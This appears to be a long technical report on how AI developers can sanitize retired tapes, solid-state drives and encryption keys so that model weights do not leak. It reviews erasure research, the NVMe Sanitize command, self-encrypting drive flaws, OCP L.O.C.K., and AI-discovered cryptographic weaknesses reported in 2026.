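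Manufacturers rate LTO cartridges for up to thirty years of storage, far longer than most servers stay in use. Companies may keep tapes for years because of a legal requirement or a lawsuit, or because nobody wants to approve their destruction. The tapes are often stored in another building, and many companies pay a contractor to collect and keep them. Each transfer adds a step to the chain of custody. A developer that replaces its storage cluster and destroys every disk may still have copies of the same checkpoints on tape in a contractor's vault, held under a retention schedule set years earlier.

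Tapes outlast the drives that can read them. LTO-8 and LTO-9 drives read only their own generation and the one before, and LTO-10 drives read only LTO-10 cartridges. An organization that has sold its old drives can no longer overwrite its old tapes or check what is on them, but anyone who buys a used drive of the right generation may be able to read them. The NSA allows such tapes to be degaussed, disintegrated into particles of about 2 mm, or incinerated above 650°C, none of which requires a tape drive.

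## What solid-state drives keep after erasure

Solid-state drives store data as electric charge in flash memory chips. The ones in training and inference servers may hold a complete model. When the computer writes new data to an address it has used before, the drive normally leaves the old data in place and erases it only when it needs the space.

### Why a drive can't overwrite flash in place

Flash chips divide their memory into pages of a few kilobytes and group the pages into blocks. A block typically holds 64 to 256 pages (Liu, Aghaei Khouzani and Yang, *ErasuCrypto*, 2017). A drive can read or write a single page, but it can erase only a whole block. Writing can only turn 1s into 0s, so a used page can't take new data until the drive erases its entire block, which sets every bit back to 1.

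Erasing is slow and wears out the memory cells. For chips that store three bits per cell, *Device-Level Optimization Techniques for Solid-State Drives* (Ren, Du and colleagues, 2025) gives typical times of 0.8 to 2 milliseconds to write a page and 10 to 15 milliseconds to erase a block. These cells last roughly 3,000 to 10,000 write-and-erase cycles. To change one page in place, a drive would have to copy out the rest of the block, erase the whole block and write everything back. Drives avoid this by writing the new version to an empty page elsewhere.

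The flash translation layer is firmware that maps the logical addresses the computer uses to physical cells. When the computer rewrites an address, the firmware writes the data to an empty page, records the new location and marks the old page as invalid. When empty blocks run short, garbage collection picks a block with many invalid pages, copies out the valid ones and erases the block. Wear leveling spreads erasures evenly over the chips, and sometimes moves data that nobody has changed. These processes can leave many copies of the same data on the drive. *Reliably Erasing Data From Flash-Based Solid State Drives* (Wei, Grupp and colleagues, 2011) describes a test that created 1,000 small files on a drive and found up to 16 stale copies of some of them.

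A solid-state drive has no record of which files the computer has deleted, so garbage collection would keep copying their pages. To prevent this, the computer sends a TRIM command that lists the addresses no longer in use. TRIM helps the drive run faster and last longer, but it doesn't force immediate erasure. *In Search of Lost Data* (Schneider, Lautner and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works in eMMC, a standard for the flash storage in phones and other small devices. After a successful TRIM, the addresses read as all zeros or all ones, but the controller may postpone the physical erasure. Someone who checks the drive through its normal connector will therefore see blank space whether or not the data is gone.

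Consider a small file that contains the password to a checkpoint store, which an engineer rewrites once with a new password and later deletes.

| Event | What the computer reads | What the flash chips hold |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer saves the file | Old password | Old password in block A |
| The engineer changes the password | New password | Old password in block A, new password in block B |
| The engineer deletes the file, and the computer sends TRIM | Blank space | Both passwords |
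| Garbage collection erases block A | Blank space | New password in block B |
| Garbage collection erases block B | Blank space | Neither password |

The last two steps may happen in either order, minutes or months later. If a technician unplugs the drive before then, the passwords stay in the chips. Wei and colleagues note that manufacturers guarantee that new flash will keep its data for at least ten years, though worn flash keeps it for a shorter time.

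### How much fits in the hidden space

A drive needs spare blocks for garbage collection and to replace blocks that wear out, so manufacturers build in more flash than they advertise. This is called over-provisioning. The computer has no addresses for the extra flash, so it can't read or write to it directly. In the drives that Wei and colleagues tested, the extra flash was 6% to 25% of the advertised capacity.

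If the same range applied to a 7.68 TB drive, the hidden space would be 0.46 to 1.92 TB. The invented trillion-parameter model takes up 0.5 TB when compressed to 4 bits per weight and 2 TB at 16 bits, so the hidden space alone could hold nearly a complete copy. This is an upper limit, because some of the space is empty or holds the drive's own records. Even so, it is thousands of times more than the 41 MB in 10,000 retired sectors of a hard disk. The space that an overwrite misses is therefore a serious concern for model weights on a solid-state drive, though a minor one on a hard disk.

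### The 2011 tests of whole-drive erasure

Wei and colleagues, most of them computer scientists at the University of California, San Diego, tested whether erasure methods designed for hard disks work on flash. They filled each drive several times with a recognizable pattern to reach as much of the hidden space as possible. They then applied an erasure method and searched the flash chips directly for the pattern instead of relying on the data the drive returned. They judged that recovering remnants from an unencrypted drive takes only moderate technical skill, less than NIST's phrase "state-of-the-art laboratory techniques" suggests.

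The researchers collected nine solid-state drives and three USB flash drives. Many drives have a built-in firmware command for erasing everything, and the manufacturer should know best how to do that.

| Result of the built-in erase command | Number of drives |
|---|---|
| Erased the data | 4 |
| Worked only if the firmware had recently restarted; otherwise erased a single address and reported a failure | 2 |
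| Reported success but left all the data in place | 1 |
| Not possible to verify, because the drive encrypts its contents | 1 |
| Command not supported (including all three USB drives) | 4 |

The most worrying drive reported that it had been erased, but a computer could still open its file system. A disposal record based on that report would have listed the drive as erased. Twelve drives are too few to estimate how common such faults were. Wei and colleagues concluded that buyers should trust no implementation until someone has tested it.

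Overwriting the whole drive with ordinary write commands worked better than the design of flash might suggest. Wei and colleagues could judge the results on eight drives that did not encrypt their data, and two passes usually removed everything. The first pass replaces the data at every address but can leave old data in the hidden space, and the second usually makes the drive reuse that space. But one drive still held about 1% of the data, or 1 GB, after twenty passes. On another, a commercial four-pass program left a single copy of the pattern, but only when the original data had been written in random order.

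One percent of a 7.68 TB drive would be about 77 GB, or nearly 4% of the invented model's 16-bit weights. That is above the 1% that RAND was unsure about. The amount left behind may not grow in proportion to the drive's size, but a developer can't count on it being too small to matter.

Wei and colleagues also put seven flash chips through a degausser that could thoroughly erase hard disks. All the data survived because flash storage isn't magnetic.

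### What remained of single files

A developer may want to remove one checkpoint and keep the rest of the drive in use. Wei and colleagues filled 1 GB files with their pattern and applied 13 published overwriting procedures, along with commercial software and ordinary deletion. No procedure removed the file in every case. They summarized the results as 4% to 75% of the contents remaining on the solid-state drives and 0.57% to 84.9% on the USB drives, although their detailed results for the solid-state drives include values as low as 0.01% for two of the procedures.

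Ordinary deletion left between 4.3% and 91.3% of a file on the solid-state drives. Overwriting a file with Gutmann's 35-pass method left 0.8% to 4.3% on those drives, but 71.7% on a USB drive. The true amounts may have been higher, because most of the procedures were run on the same drive, and a later one could have overwritten data that an earlier one missed.

Overwriting a drive's free space also failed to erase deleted files. Wei and colleagues deleted a set of small files, overwrote the free space 100 times, and still recovered 79% to 87% of the data on a solid-state drive and 53% to 64% on a USB drive.

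These percentages don't carry over directly to files as large as model weights. Most of the solid-state drives had capacities of 30 to 120 GB, so even 6% of hidden space was enough for a whole 1 GB file. If a 2 TB file is overwritten on a nearly full 7.68 TB drive with 6% of hidden space, at most 0.46 TB of the old version, or 23%, could survive. That is still well above the 10% of a model's size that RAND suggested treating as equivalent to the whole model.

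### Designs for deleting files from a drive in use

Wei and colleagues proposed a change to the flash translation layer called scrubbing. The drive would turn all the remaining 1s in a stale page into 0s, which destroys the contents without erasing the block. This caused no errors in chips that store one bit per cell. In chips that store two, it always damaged one other page, so the drive would have to move that page's data before scrubbing. Five of the nine two-bit chips also developed further errors in neighboring data after 2 to 46 scrubs.

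Chipmakers have since moved to 3D flash, which stacks cells in many layers. *Page-overwrite data sanitization in 3D NAND flash*, a 2025 paper, reports that overwriting single pages in commercial 3D chips significantly disturbs erased cells in adjacent pages. The 2011 form of scrubbing therefore doesn't suit current chips. The paper proposes a remedy called PULSE.

*ErasuCrypto* combines two ways of deleting a page. The drive encrypts each small group of pages with its own key, and can then delete a page by erasing its block or destroying its key. Either way, the drive must first move any valid data that shares the block or key. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with three blocks that contain 10 stale pages and 14 valid ones.

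| Method | Blocks erased | Pages moved |
|---|---|---|
| Erase every block with a stale page | 3 | 14 |
| Destroy every key that protects a stale page | 1 | 15 |
| Choose the cheaper method for each page | 2 | 3 |

In simulations of a 64 GB drive using activity records from four real servers, choosing between erasing data and destroying keys cut the overhead of deletion by 71% compared with erasing alone and 37% compared with destroying keys alone. All three approaches removed every stale page.

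Ren and colleagues list about a dozen other research designs for secure deletion on flash. They depend on the drive's firmware or the file system, so a customer can't simply add them to an ordinary drive. They would be most useful to a developer that wants deleted checkpoints to disappear while a server is still running. When a drive is retired, nothing on it needs to be kept, so erasing the whole drive is simpler.

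### SAFE and the problem of checking

The drive that falsely reported success led Steven Swanson and Michael Wei (2011) to propose, in *SAFE* (Scramble and Finally Erase), a procedure whose result an outsider could check. It requires a drive that encrypts everything it stores. The drive first destroys the key, which takes less than a second and protects the data in an emergency. It then erases every block, writes a known pattern to every page and erases the blocks again. It stops before writing the internal records it needs to work again, so anyone who examines the chips at this point should find them blank. After that inspection, a separate command makes the drive usable.

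SAFE includes the erasure because an outsider can't easily confirm that a drive has destroyed a key, since the chips contain what looks like random data both before and after. Erasing adds little time. In Swanson and Wei's tests, drives could erase their contents in 7 to 59 seconds, and larger drives need not take much longer because they can erase many chips at once.

The US Coast Guard later sanitized a removable storage module on which the San Diego researchers had written their pattern. Wei and Swanson reported in *Challenges in Reliably Sanitizing Solid State Disks* that 99% of the module was blank and 1% contained data they could not identify, which might have been an encrypted form of the pattern. The manufacturer's engineers had to write a report to establish that the unidentified data was firmware and the drive's own records. A company that retires thousands of drives can't ask for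 such a report for each one.

### The Sanitize command

None of the drives in the 2011 tests supported the Sanitize command, which was still a draft. It now exists for all the main types of drive, including those that use NVMe, the interface of most fast solid-state drives in data centers. Arch Linux's *NVME-SANITIZE(1)*, a manual page for a program that sends the command, lists three methods: block erase, overwrite and crypto erase, which destroys the drive's encryption key. Block erase is the natural choice for flash, and according to the Storage Networking Industry Association (SNIA), it erases an entire drive in seconds to minutes.

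Sanitize reaches more of the drive than older commands do. *A Certification Program for Sanitizing SSDs* (Suhler, 2018) explains that the command's designers meant it to erase all storage that either the computer or the firmware can access, however long that takes. This includes the hidden space. Geldman and Hatfield, engineers at the drive makers Kioxia and Seagate, write that Sanitize affects everything that is, was or could be user data, and that the drive blocks reads and writes until the operation ends.

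A technician can easily choose the wrong command, because several have similar names. SNIA's *Is the Data Really Gone?* lists NVMe's Format command, the older ATA erase command that Wei and colleagues tested, and TRIM among the commands that act only on logical addresses and may leave physical copies behind. Staff could make this mistake if a disposal procedure tells them to "securely erase" a drive without naming the command.

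The drive also has to support Sanitize. A Micron product flyer lists Sanitize and block erase for all eleven client and data-center models. Older consumer drives may lack them. User tests in the forum thread *List of NVMe Drives' Format/Sanitize Support* show that the Samsung 950 PRO supports none of the three Sanitize methods. Such a drive is more likely to be in a researcher's workstation than in a server, but untracked copies of the weights also tend to end up on workstations.

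Verifying an erasure has been harder than issuing the command. A drive stores error-correcting codes with its data, and a block erase or crypto erase can leave them invalid, so that any later attempt to read the drive fails. Suhler (2023) reports in *Storage Sanitization* that some manufacturers worked around this by making devices that return made-up data without accessing the flash. A technician who reads only zeros from such a drive therefore can't tell whether the chips were erased.

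NVM Express, the organization behind the NVMe standard, has since added a remedy called Post-Sanitize Media Verification (Suhler, 2024, *Storage Sanitization*). If the owner requests it, the drive enters a state after a successful Sanitize operation in which it allows reads of the actual media. The program documented by Arch Linux already has options to enter and leave this state. SAFE similarly pauses between erasing a drive and making it usable again, but it lets an examiner bypass the firmware and look at the chips. The NVMe state makes erasure easier to check, but it might not expose a drive with faulty firmware, because that firmware still answers the read commands.

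### Charge left in erased cells

Even a correct block erase may leave a physical trace. A flash cell stores bits as an amount of charge, and erasing draws the charge out. Ren and colleagues explain that some electrons stay behind if the voltage is too low or the pulse too short, and that worn cells are more prone to this. Wei and colleagues noted in 2011, without measuring it, that an erased cell's voltage may vary with the value it held before. They understood from conversations with people in the industry that one erasure might be enough for chips that store several bits per cell, where the drive has to control the voltage more tightly, but possibly not for chips that store only one. SAFE therefore erases every block twice, with a known pattern written in between.

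*Security Vulnerabilities in 3D NAND Flash Memory*, a 2026 dissertation from Colorado State University, shows experimentally that data can persist in 3D flash after a block erase and be recovered. This does not establish how much of a terabyte-sized file would survive an erase on a large data-center drive.

This risk is remote for most owners, since an attacker would need laboratory skills and the physical drive. An AI developer has more reason than most to worry about state agencies, which can wait for better recovery methods. If the drive encrypted the weights before storing them, any surviving trace is encrypted and useless without the key. If the weights were stored unencrypted, the dissertation's findings are a good reason to destroy the drive after erasing it.

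### How well the old results describe current drives

Few independent tests have checked whether current enterprise drives erase themselves properly. When someone on a cryptography mailing list asked for recent studies, Gilmore (2024), in *Data remanence on solid state storage*, recommended the 2011 paper. He found no other source as rigorous and called for someone to repeat the work on 2025 hardware. Manufacturers' lists of supported commands can't replace such tests, because the drive that kept all its data in 2011 also reported support for the command it failed to carry out.

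The largest recent study of leftover data on flash storage, by Schneider and colleagues, examined 614 USB drives sold as new, most of them ordered in 2018 for a few dollars each. They found user data on 75 (12%). Two of these held pictures apparently used to test the drives before shipping. The researchers attributed the data on the other 73 to recycled memory chips, some of which had come from smart TVs, printers and voice recorders. They expected a lower rate for better brands, so the 12% is weak evidence about enterprise drives. But the study does show that recyclers remove flash chips from old devices and resell them without reliably erasing them. Removing a drive's circuit board or breaking its case is therefore not enough to protect its data.

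Some of the 2011 findings still hold because they follow from how flash works. Current drives still write new data to a different place, keep spare capacity that the computer can't address, and leave stale pages until garbage collection. Ren and colleagues describe all of this as standard and say it makes ordinary overwriting ineffective. The built-in erase commands failed on three of the seven drives that Wei and colleagues could check, but these were early products with an older command, and current firmware may be much better or may have different faults.

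A large AI developer could test whether a Sanitize operation leaves data on its own drives. It buys thousands of identical drives, so it can sacrifice a few of each model and firmware version and have a laboratory examine the chips after the operation. The test should follow the steps technicians use when they retire a server, because two of the drives tested in 2011 erased correctly only when they had just been restarted. A test on freshly started drives would have passed both.

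## How encryption and key destruction protect retired media

If a developer encrypts its weights before they reach a drive's memory cells or platters, every stale page, retired sector and old backup holds only encrypted data. The developer can then make all of it unreadable by destroying the key, so it has to be sure of erasing a few dozen bytes rather than terabytes. This method is called cryptographic erase, and NIST accepts it under certain conditions for Purge, the middle of its three levels of sanitization.

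### How cryptographic erase works

Storage encryption uses a symmetric cipher, which encrypts and decrypts data with the same key. The usual choice is the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), often with a 256-bit (32-byte) key.

The drive or the encryption software generates a random data key and uses it to encrypt everything it writes. If that key were stored unprotected beside the data, anyone with the drive could decrypt the data, so a second key, the wrapping key, encrypts the data key. The wrapping key may come from a password, a security chip in the server or a key server on the network. Using two keys lets the owner change a password without re-encrypting the whole drive, because only the 32-byte data key has to be encrypted again.

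| Item | Where it usually is | After cryptographic erase |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted weights | All over the medium, including areas the computer can't address | Still there, but unreadable |
| Data key in usable form | Working memory of the drive or server | Gone |
| Wrapped data key | A small reserved area of the medium | Gone, or useless without the wrapping key |
| Wrapping key | A password, security chip or key server | Gone, if the owner chose to destroy this key |

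To make the data unreadable, the owner only needs to erase all copies of the data key or all copies of a key that protected it, according to a drive-encryption specification from the Open Compute Project (OCP, 2025), an industry group that publishes open designs for data-center hardware.

A developer can also encrypt each checkpoint with its own data key. Destroying that key makes every copy of the checkpoint unreadable, including replicas on 1,000 drives, stale pages in the drives' hidden space and a tape in a contractor's vault. Nobody has to find those copies or own a machine that can read them, and the drives can stay in use. Overwriting reaches only the copies that someone knows about. The developer still needs a complete inventory of keys, instead of one of drives.

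### Encryption in the drive, the operating system or the application

Encryption can happen at three points on the way to storage. The choice matters most when a drive fails and can no longer carry out an erase command.

| Where encryption happens | Where the wrapping key usually is | Does it protect a failed drive? |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the drive | Inside the drive, unless the owner sets a password or supplies a key | Only if unlocking the drive requires a secret kept elsewhere |
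| Operating system or file system | A password, the server's security chip or a key server | Yes, if the key doesn't leave with the drive |
| Application | Usually a key server | Yes, but only for files the application encrypted |

A self-encrypting drive encrypts data in its own hardware, without slowing the server. It does this from the first write, whether or not anyone has set a password. Without a password, the drive unlocks itself whenever it has power and returns readable data to any computer, so its encryption only makes erasure faster. If the drive fails before someone sends the erase command, it leaves the building with both the data and the key, and a repair might make both usable again. Listing a broken drive as "encrypted" in an asset register therefore doesn't establish that its contents are safe.

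When the operating system encrypts data, the drive never receives it in readable form, so the owner can destroy the wrapping key on another machine even if the drive no longer works. The usual system on Linux is LUKS, which can encrypt a whole file system, including file names, and normally keeps the wrapped data key in a header at the start of the drive. On a solid-state drive, overwriting that header may leave an old copy in the hidden space, so the owner should also destroy the password or key that unwraps the data key.

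Operators don't want to type a password into thousands of servers after every restart, so they may let each server unlock its drives with a key from a chip on its own motherboard. A drive removed from its server is then safe, but a server sold with its drives may still contain everything needed to unlock them. Keeping the keys on a separate server on the developer's network avoids this problem, because the retired server can't reach it.

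Application encryption starts earliest, when the training software encrypts a checkpoint before sending it to storage. The file stays encrypted in every replica and backup, but the protection ends when a program decrypts it. An inference server has to decrypt the weights to run them, and if it saves the decrypted weights on a local drive to start faster next time, that drive holds a complete readable copy. Application encryption also doesn't cover other sensitive material, such as passwords in configuration files, which has only whatever protection the server provides.

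A developer can combine the three kinds of encryption. It might encrypt checkpoints in the application, encrypt every server's drives in the operating system to cover caches and researchers' copies, and use the drives' built-in encryption as a second, independent way to erase the data at retirement.

### The conditions for cryptographic erase

Encryption has to be on before any sensitive data is written to the drive. If a team turns it on later, the software encrypts the existing files, but a solid-state drive writes the encrypted versions to new pages and may keep the old, readable ones. Destroying the key has no effect on those old pages. A self-encrypting drive avoids this problem by encrypting from the factory onward, whereas software encryption depends on someone enabling it when they install the server.

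The keys also have to be random. There are 2^256 possible 256-bit keys, and a computer testing a million of them per second would need about 10^63 years to try them all. But if the wrapping key comes from a password of eight lower-case letters, there are only 26^8 possibilities, or about 209 billion, and the same computer could try them all in 58 hours. If the wrapped data key is still on the drive, it is only as secure as that password, even if the data key itself is random.

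Surviving copies of the key are harder to rule out, because developers have good reasons to make them. Losing the only key to a set of weights would destroy a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train, so a careful organization backs up its key server or deposits keys with a trusted party (escrow). If an administrator destroys a key on Tuesday, Monday's backup of the key server still contains it, and the erase is incomplete until that backup expires. Keys can also end up where nobody meant to put them. OCP's specification assumes an attacker who first steals memory dumps or logs from a running drive and later steals the drive itself.

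In the final version of its sanitization guidelines, NIST (2025) expanded the types of key that owners may use for cryptographic erase and referred them to ISO/IEC 19790, an international standard for cryptographic modules, for destroying keys. It also clarified when keys managed outside the device are "potentially acceptable". This caution makes sense because an outside party that manages a key may also hold copies the drive's owner doesn't know about. Cloud customers who hold their own keys face a similar issue.

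The last condition is that the encryption is implemented correctly. Owners can check their own passwords and backups, but a self-encrypting drive relies on the manufacturer's firmware to handle the keys, and few customers can inspect that firmware.

### Flaws in self-encrypting drives

The best-known study of that firmware is *Self-Encrypting Deception*, which Meijer and van Gastel presented at a security conference in 2019. They reverse-engineered the firmware of solid-state drives that three manufacturers had produced between 2014 and 2018, including internal SATA and NVMe drives and portable USB drives. A summary by Open University of the Netherlands names the brands as Crucial, Samsung and SanDisk.

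Meijer and van Gastel found critical weaknesses in the built-in encryption of many of the drive models they examined, though in theory such encryption should protect data at least as well as encryption in software. On some models, an attacker with the drive could read the data without the owner's password.

One class of flaw was in the link between the password and the data key. In a sound design, the drive needs the password to unwrap the key. In some of the drives, the key didn't depend on the password at all. The firmware only checked that the password was correct before using the key, and an attacker could bypass that check.

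According to ITPro's *Researchers expose 'critical vulnerabilities' in SSD encryption*, another flaw was that many drives came with a master password set by the manufacturer, and an attacker who obtained it could bypass the user's password.

Wear leveling caused another flaw. TechSpot's *Hardware-based disk encryption can be bypassed in certain SSDs* quotes the researchers' example of a drive that initially stores its data key unprotected. When the owner sets a password, the drive saves an encrypted version of the key, but wear leveling may put it in a different place on the chip. The unprotected version then remains in the old location until something overwrites it.

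These flaws have different consequences for retired drives. A password bypass matters if the drive leaves with its key intact, either because the drive failed or because someone assumed that locking it was enough. If the drive has really destroyed its key, bypassing the password doesn't expose the data. The wear-leveling flaw is more serious for cryptographic erase. A drive that can leave an old copy of its key behind after a password change might also do so after an erase, and that copy would be enough to decrypt the whole drive.

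TechSpot reported that Crucial released new firmware for all affected drives, while Samsung updated its T3 and T5 portable drives but advised owners of its internal EVO drives to use software encryption. The university had not named any Seagate drives, but Seagate told CERT/CC, a US center that coordinates reports of security flaws, that its self-encrypting drives had certified protections against the threats in the study.

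Software encryption was a remedy only if it was in use. At the time, BitLocker, Windows' built-in encryption program, could rely on a drive's hardware encryption where available instead of encrypting the data in software. An owner who believed that Windows was encrypting the data might therefore have depended entirely on the drive's faulty firmware.

The study covered only a few brands, and the products are now at least eight years old, so it can't establish how common such flaws are in current data-center drives. But Huffman and Prewitt (2024), who worked as engineers at two of the largest buyers, Google and Microsoft, told a conference that drive encryption varied in quality, that auditing it was "a chore", and that fixing drives already in service was "herculean".

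### Open designs for keys in data-center drives

Huffman and Prewitt were introducing OCP L.O.C.K. (Layered Open-source Cryptographic Key management), a shared design for handling the keys in self-encrypting drives. OCP says cloud companies wanted it because they don't allow customer data to leave the data center and generally don't trust existing drives to erase their own keys. The specification cites Meijer and van Gastel as grounds for that distrust. The companies therefore destroy every drive by default. OCP hopes a more trustworthy erase would let them reuse drives and reduce electronic waste.

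L.O.C.K. moves control of the data keys from the manufacturer's firmware to Caliptra, an open-source security block that chip designers can build into a drive's controller. The firmware can request that Caliptra load a key into the encryption hardware, but it cannot read the key. The encryption hardware must also discard its keys whenever the power goes off. The attackers OCP considered include nation-states that steal a drive, take it apart and run their own firmware on it, even firmware signed with the manufacturer's stolen signing key.

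The drive needs several secrets to use a data key. One belongs to the data's owner and may depend on a password. Another, the epoch key, belongs to the drive and protects every data key on it. The drive calculates the epoch key from two components, and destroying either one erases the whole drive.

The two components are in different places because flash memory can leave traces of replaced data. The drive keeps the first in ordinary flash, where it is easy to replace. The second comes from a random value in fuses, tiny elements on the chip that change permanently when the chip writes to them. Wear leveling doesn't apply to fuses, so no old copy is left in another location. OCP intends this design to stop even an advanced attacker from recovering the keys after an erase.

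L.O.C.K. also makes erasure easier to prove. The security block reports whether each component has been destroyed, and the drive can't load new data keys until it has generated a replacement. CHIPS Alliance, the open-hardware organization that hosts Caliptra's code, calls this feature attested secure erase. The chip signs its report with its own key, so a data center can check that the report came from that chip and file a signed record for every drive. The record is only as reliable as the chip that signed it, but outsiders can read the source code, and OCP expects a security review of each product to confirm that the manufacturer integrated the design correctly.

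The most useful part of L.O.C.K. for failed drives is an option that lets the data center require one or more access keys, which the drive never stores permanently. A key server sends these keys when the drive starts up, encrypted so that the computer relaying them can't read them. If the drive fails, the operator deletes its access key from the server, and the data can't be decrypted even though the drive never received an erase command. This gives drive encryption the main advantage of operating-system encryption. But OCP also allows drives to run without any access key, for compatibility with older systems. A developer that leaves L.O.C.K. drives in that mode gets the stronger erase command but has no external key to delete when a drive fails.

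OCP released version 1.0 of L.O.C.K. in September 2025. Microsoft had developed the design with Google, Samsung, Kioxia and Solidigm, and its hardware code became part of Caliptra 2.1. Google and Microsoft have committed to using L.O.C.K. in their storage products. *OCP LOCK Integration* (Halvorsen, Lundin and Andersen, 2025), released that autumn, gives drive makers instructions for building it into their drives. An undated revision of the specification lists several changes to how the drive combines and protects its keys.

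Certification was still under discussion a year later. Two Samsung engineers were scheduled to speak in October 2026 about the gaps between L.O.C.K. and FIPS, the US government's requirements for cryptographic products (CHIPS Alliance, 2026). Many government and corporate buyers need FIPS validation, so those gaps could slow adoption. A developer retiring drives in 2026 will mostly have bought them before L.O.C.K. existed, so it has to rely on software encryption, physical destruction or the older firmware.

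### Keeping ciphertext until the encryption weakens

Cryptographic erase leaves the encrypted weights on the drive. Someone who buys the drive can copy them and wait, perhaps for decades, until a weakness in the encryption makes them readable. Security agencies call this "harvest now, decrypt later". The term usually refers to intercepted network traffic, but the buyer of a discarded drive gets encrypted data without having to intercept it.

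How much this matters depends on how long the data must stay secret. In *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin points out that the NSA wants to keep some secrets for 75 years or more, but he doesn't mind if someone can read his Amazon purchases by then. Model weights are somewhere in between, because they can remain dangerous long after newer models have reduced their commercial value.

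The risk also depends on which kind of encryption protects the data key. Public-key encryption uses a public key to encrypt and a private key to decrypt. Its security depends on mathematical problems that are hard to solve, such as finding the factors of a very large number. It is too slow for large files, but programs may use it to encrypt a data key. For example, a backup program can encrypt each data key with a company's public key and store the encrypted key at the front of the backup file, while the private key stays in a safe.

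This arrangement has a serious weakness over long periods. If the company destroys the private key and discards the tapes, anyone who later breaks the public-key method can recover the data key from the file itself and decrypt the data without breaking AES. The cryptographic erase would then fail years after the company had carried it out correctly. Wrapping the data key with a random AES key avoids this because there is no public key to attack.

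#### The December 2026 findings

The distinction became more urgent in December 2026. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that US agencies had announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but that the agencies said the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat. In their December 5 statement, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies said the flaws were in the underlying mathematics but did not name an algorithm.

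Anthropic and OpenAI do not mention AES, symmetric encryption or stored data, but their recommended remedy suggests that the problem lies in public-key cryptography. They call for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography because it relies on different mathematics. NIST standardized post-quantum cryptography to resist future quantum computers. Those standards replace public-key methods, so adopting them would not fix a weakness in AES.

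The NSA's advice supports the same reading. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) found that every algorithm on the agency's list of those to look for was a public-key method. He inferred that the 256-bit elliptic curves, which secure much of the internet, are probably broken or much weaker than thought. The list did not include RSA, an older method based on factoring, and Bellovin also concluded that the AI systems had probably made no progress on factoring. But Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, records advice from Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves are affected. Until someone publishes the details, a developer has little reason to trust either one to wrap the keys to its weights for decades.

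Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, and to finish the critical ones sooner. For stored data, this means wrapping the data keys again with a new method. Rewrapping protects drives and tapes that the company still has, but not a drive that left in 2025 with a data key wrapped the old way, because the new owner already has the old wrapped key. A developer planning its migration should therefore find out which retired media carried wrapped keys, as well as which current systems use the affected algorithms.

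Replacing one public-key method with another also carries some risk. NIST (2026) says it remains confident in its post-quantum standards after assessing Anthropic's published research, but researchers have had less time to look for attacks on newer methods. SIKE, a candidate in NIST's selection process, had been under review for several years when researchers broke it in about an hour on a laptop. As a precaution, system designers can combine an older and a newer method so that an attacker has to break both. L.O.C.K. supports this for the access keys sent to its drives.

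#### How secure AES is

AI has also produced new results against AES, but none threatens stored data. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on a reduced version of AES-128, the variant with 128-bit keys, that scrambles data in 7 rounds instead of the full 10. The attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier attack of its kind. Claude Mythos Preview found it using about $100,000 worth of computing.

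The attack remains far from practical even against the weakened cipher. The attacker has to choose about 2^105 blocks and have the owner encrypt them all with the same secret key. A 30 TB disk holds only about 2^41 blocks, roughly 2^64 (18 billion billion) times too few. Someone who buys a retired disk also can't have any blocks encrypted, because the key is gone.

Less studied ciphers may be at greater risk. Claude Mythos Preview also attacked a version of LEA, a cipher for small devices, reduced from 24 rounds to 13. The best previous attack needed 2^98 pairs of chosen inputs, but the new one needs fewer than 2^30 inputs and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. The full version of LEA is still unbroken, but the size of the improvement is a good reason to encrypt weights with AES, which has withstood 25 years of attacks, rather than with a less studied cipher.

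Quantum computers threaten AES much less than they threaten RSA and elliptic curves. The best known general quantum method for searching keys would halve the effective length of an AES key, so a 256-bit key would still provide about 128 bits of security. At a billion billion guesses per second, trying 2^128 keys would take about ten trillion years. A developer that expects its weights to stay sensitive for a long time therefore has a reason to choose 256-bit keys over 128-bit ones.

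If data is encrypted with random 256-bit AES keys and no public-key wrapping, an adversary is more likely to read it years later by finding a forgotten copy of the key than by breaking AES. An adversary who kept an image of a drive from 2026 could decrypt it with a key found in 2036 on an old backup tape or in a former employee's files. Each copy of the key therefore has to be destroyed or kept secret for as long as the weights matter, even if the drive left the company years ago.

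The owner can remove most of this risk by erasing the ciphertext as well as the key. On a working solid-state drive, a block erase adds seconds to minutes, and whoever buys the drive afterwards should have no ciphertext to store. Erasing a large hard disk takes more than a day, which may make physical destruction cheaper. A failed drive can't carry out any erase command, so its owner must either destroy it or let the ciphertext leave the building.

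## What the sanitization standards require

An organization that retires a drive has to decide how thoroughly to sanitize it, which technique to use and what evidence to keep. The main US guidance is NIST's Special Publication (SP) 800-88, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, which dates from 2006. Chandramouli and Hibbard completed its second revision on September 26, 2025, replacing the 2014 version. NIST writes the guidelines for federal agencies, and other organizations may follow them voluntarily. The guidelines therefore bind an AI developer only through a contract or the developer's own policy.

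### Clear, Purge and Destroy

Clear replaces the data at every address the user can reach, usually with standard write commands. It protects against someone who connects the drive to a computer and runs simple recovery software. Purge makes recovery infeasible even with state-of-the-art laboratory techniques, and may leave the device reusable. Destroy also makes recovery infeasible with those techniques, but the medium can't store data afterwards.

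Destroy is therefore no stronger than Purge by definition. Its practical advantages are that it doesn't depend on the drive's firmware to carry out a command and that it works on a drive that has failed.

The final text advises using Purge "instead of the clear sanitization method" wherever possible, as quoted in Connolly's *NIST 800-88 Rev.2*, an article for Blancco. Blancco sells erasure software and so benefits from the advice, but the wording is NIST's.

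### Why people still cite the three-pass overwrite

Some organizations still specify "DoD 5220.22-M", a US Department of Defense manual for contractors that handle classified information. The procedure associated with it overwrites a disk with one character, then that character's complement, then random data. According to SK TES (2022), a company that disposes of computer equipment, this procedure was the usual benchmark before NIST's guidelines and was not designed for solid-state drives. It probably remains in use partly because a number of passes is easy to write into a contract and check on a report.

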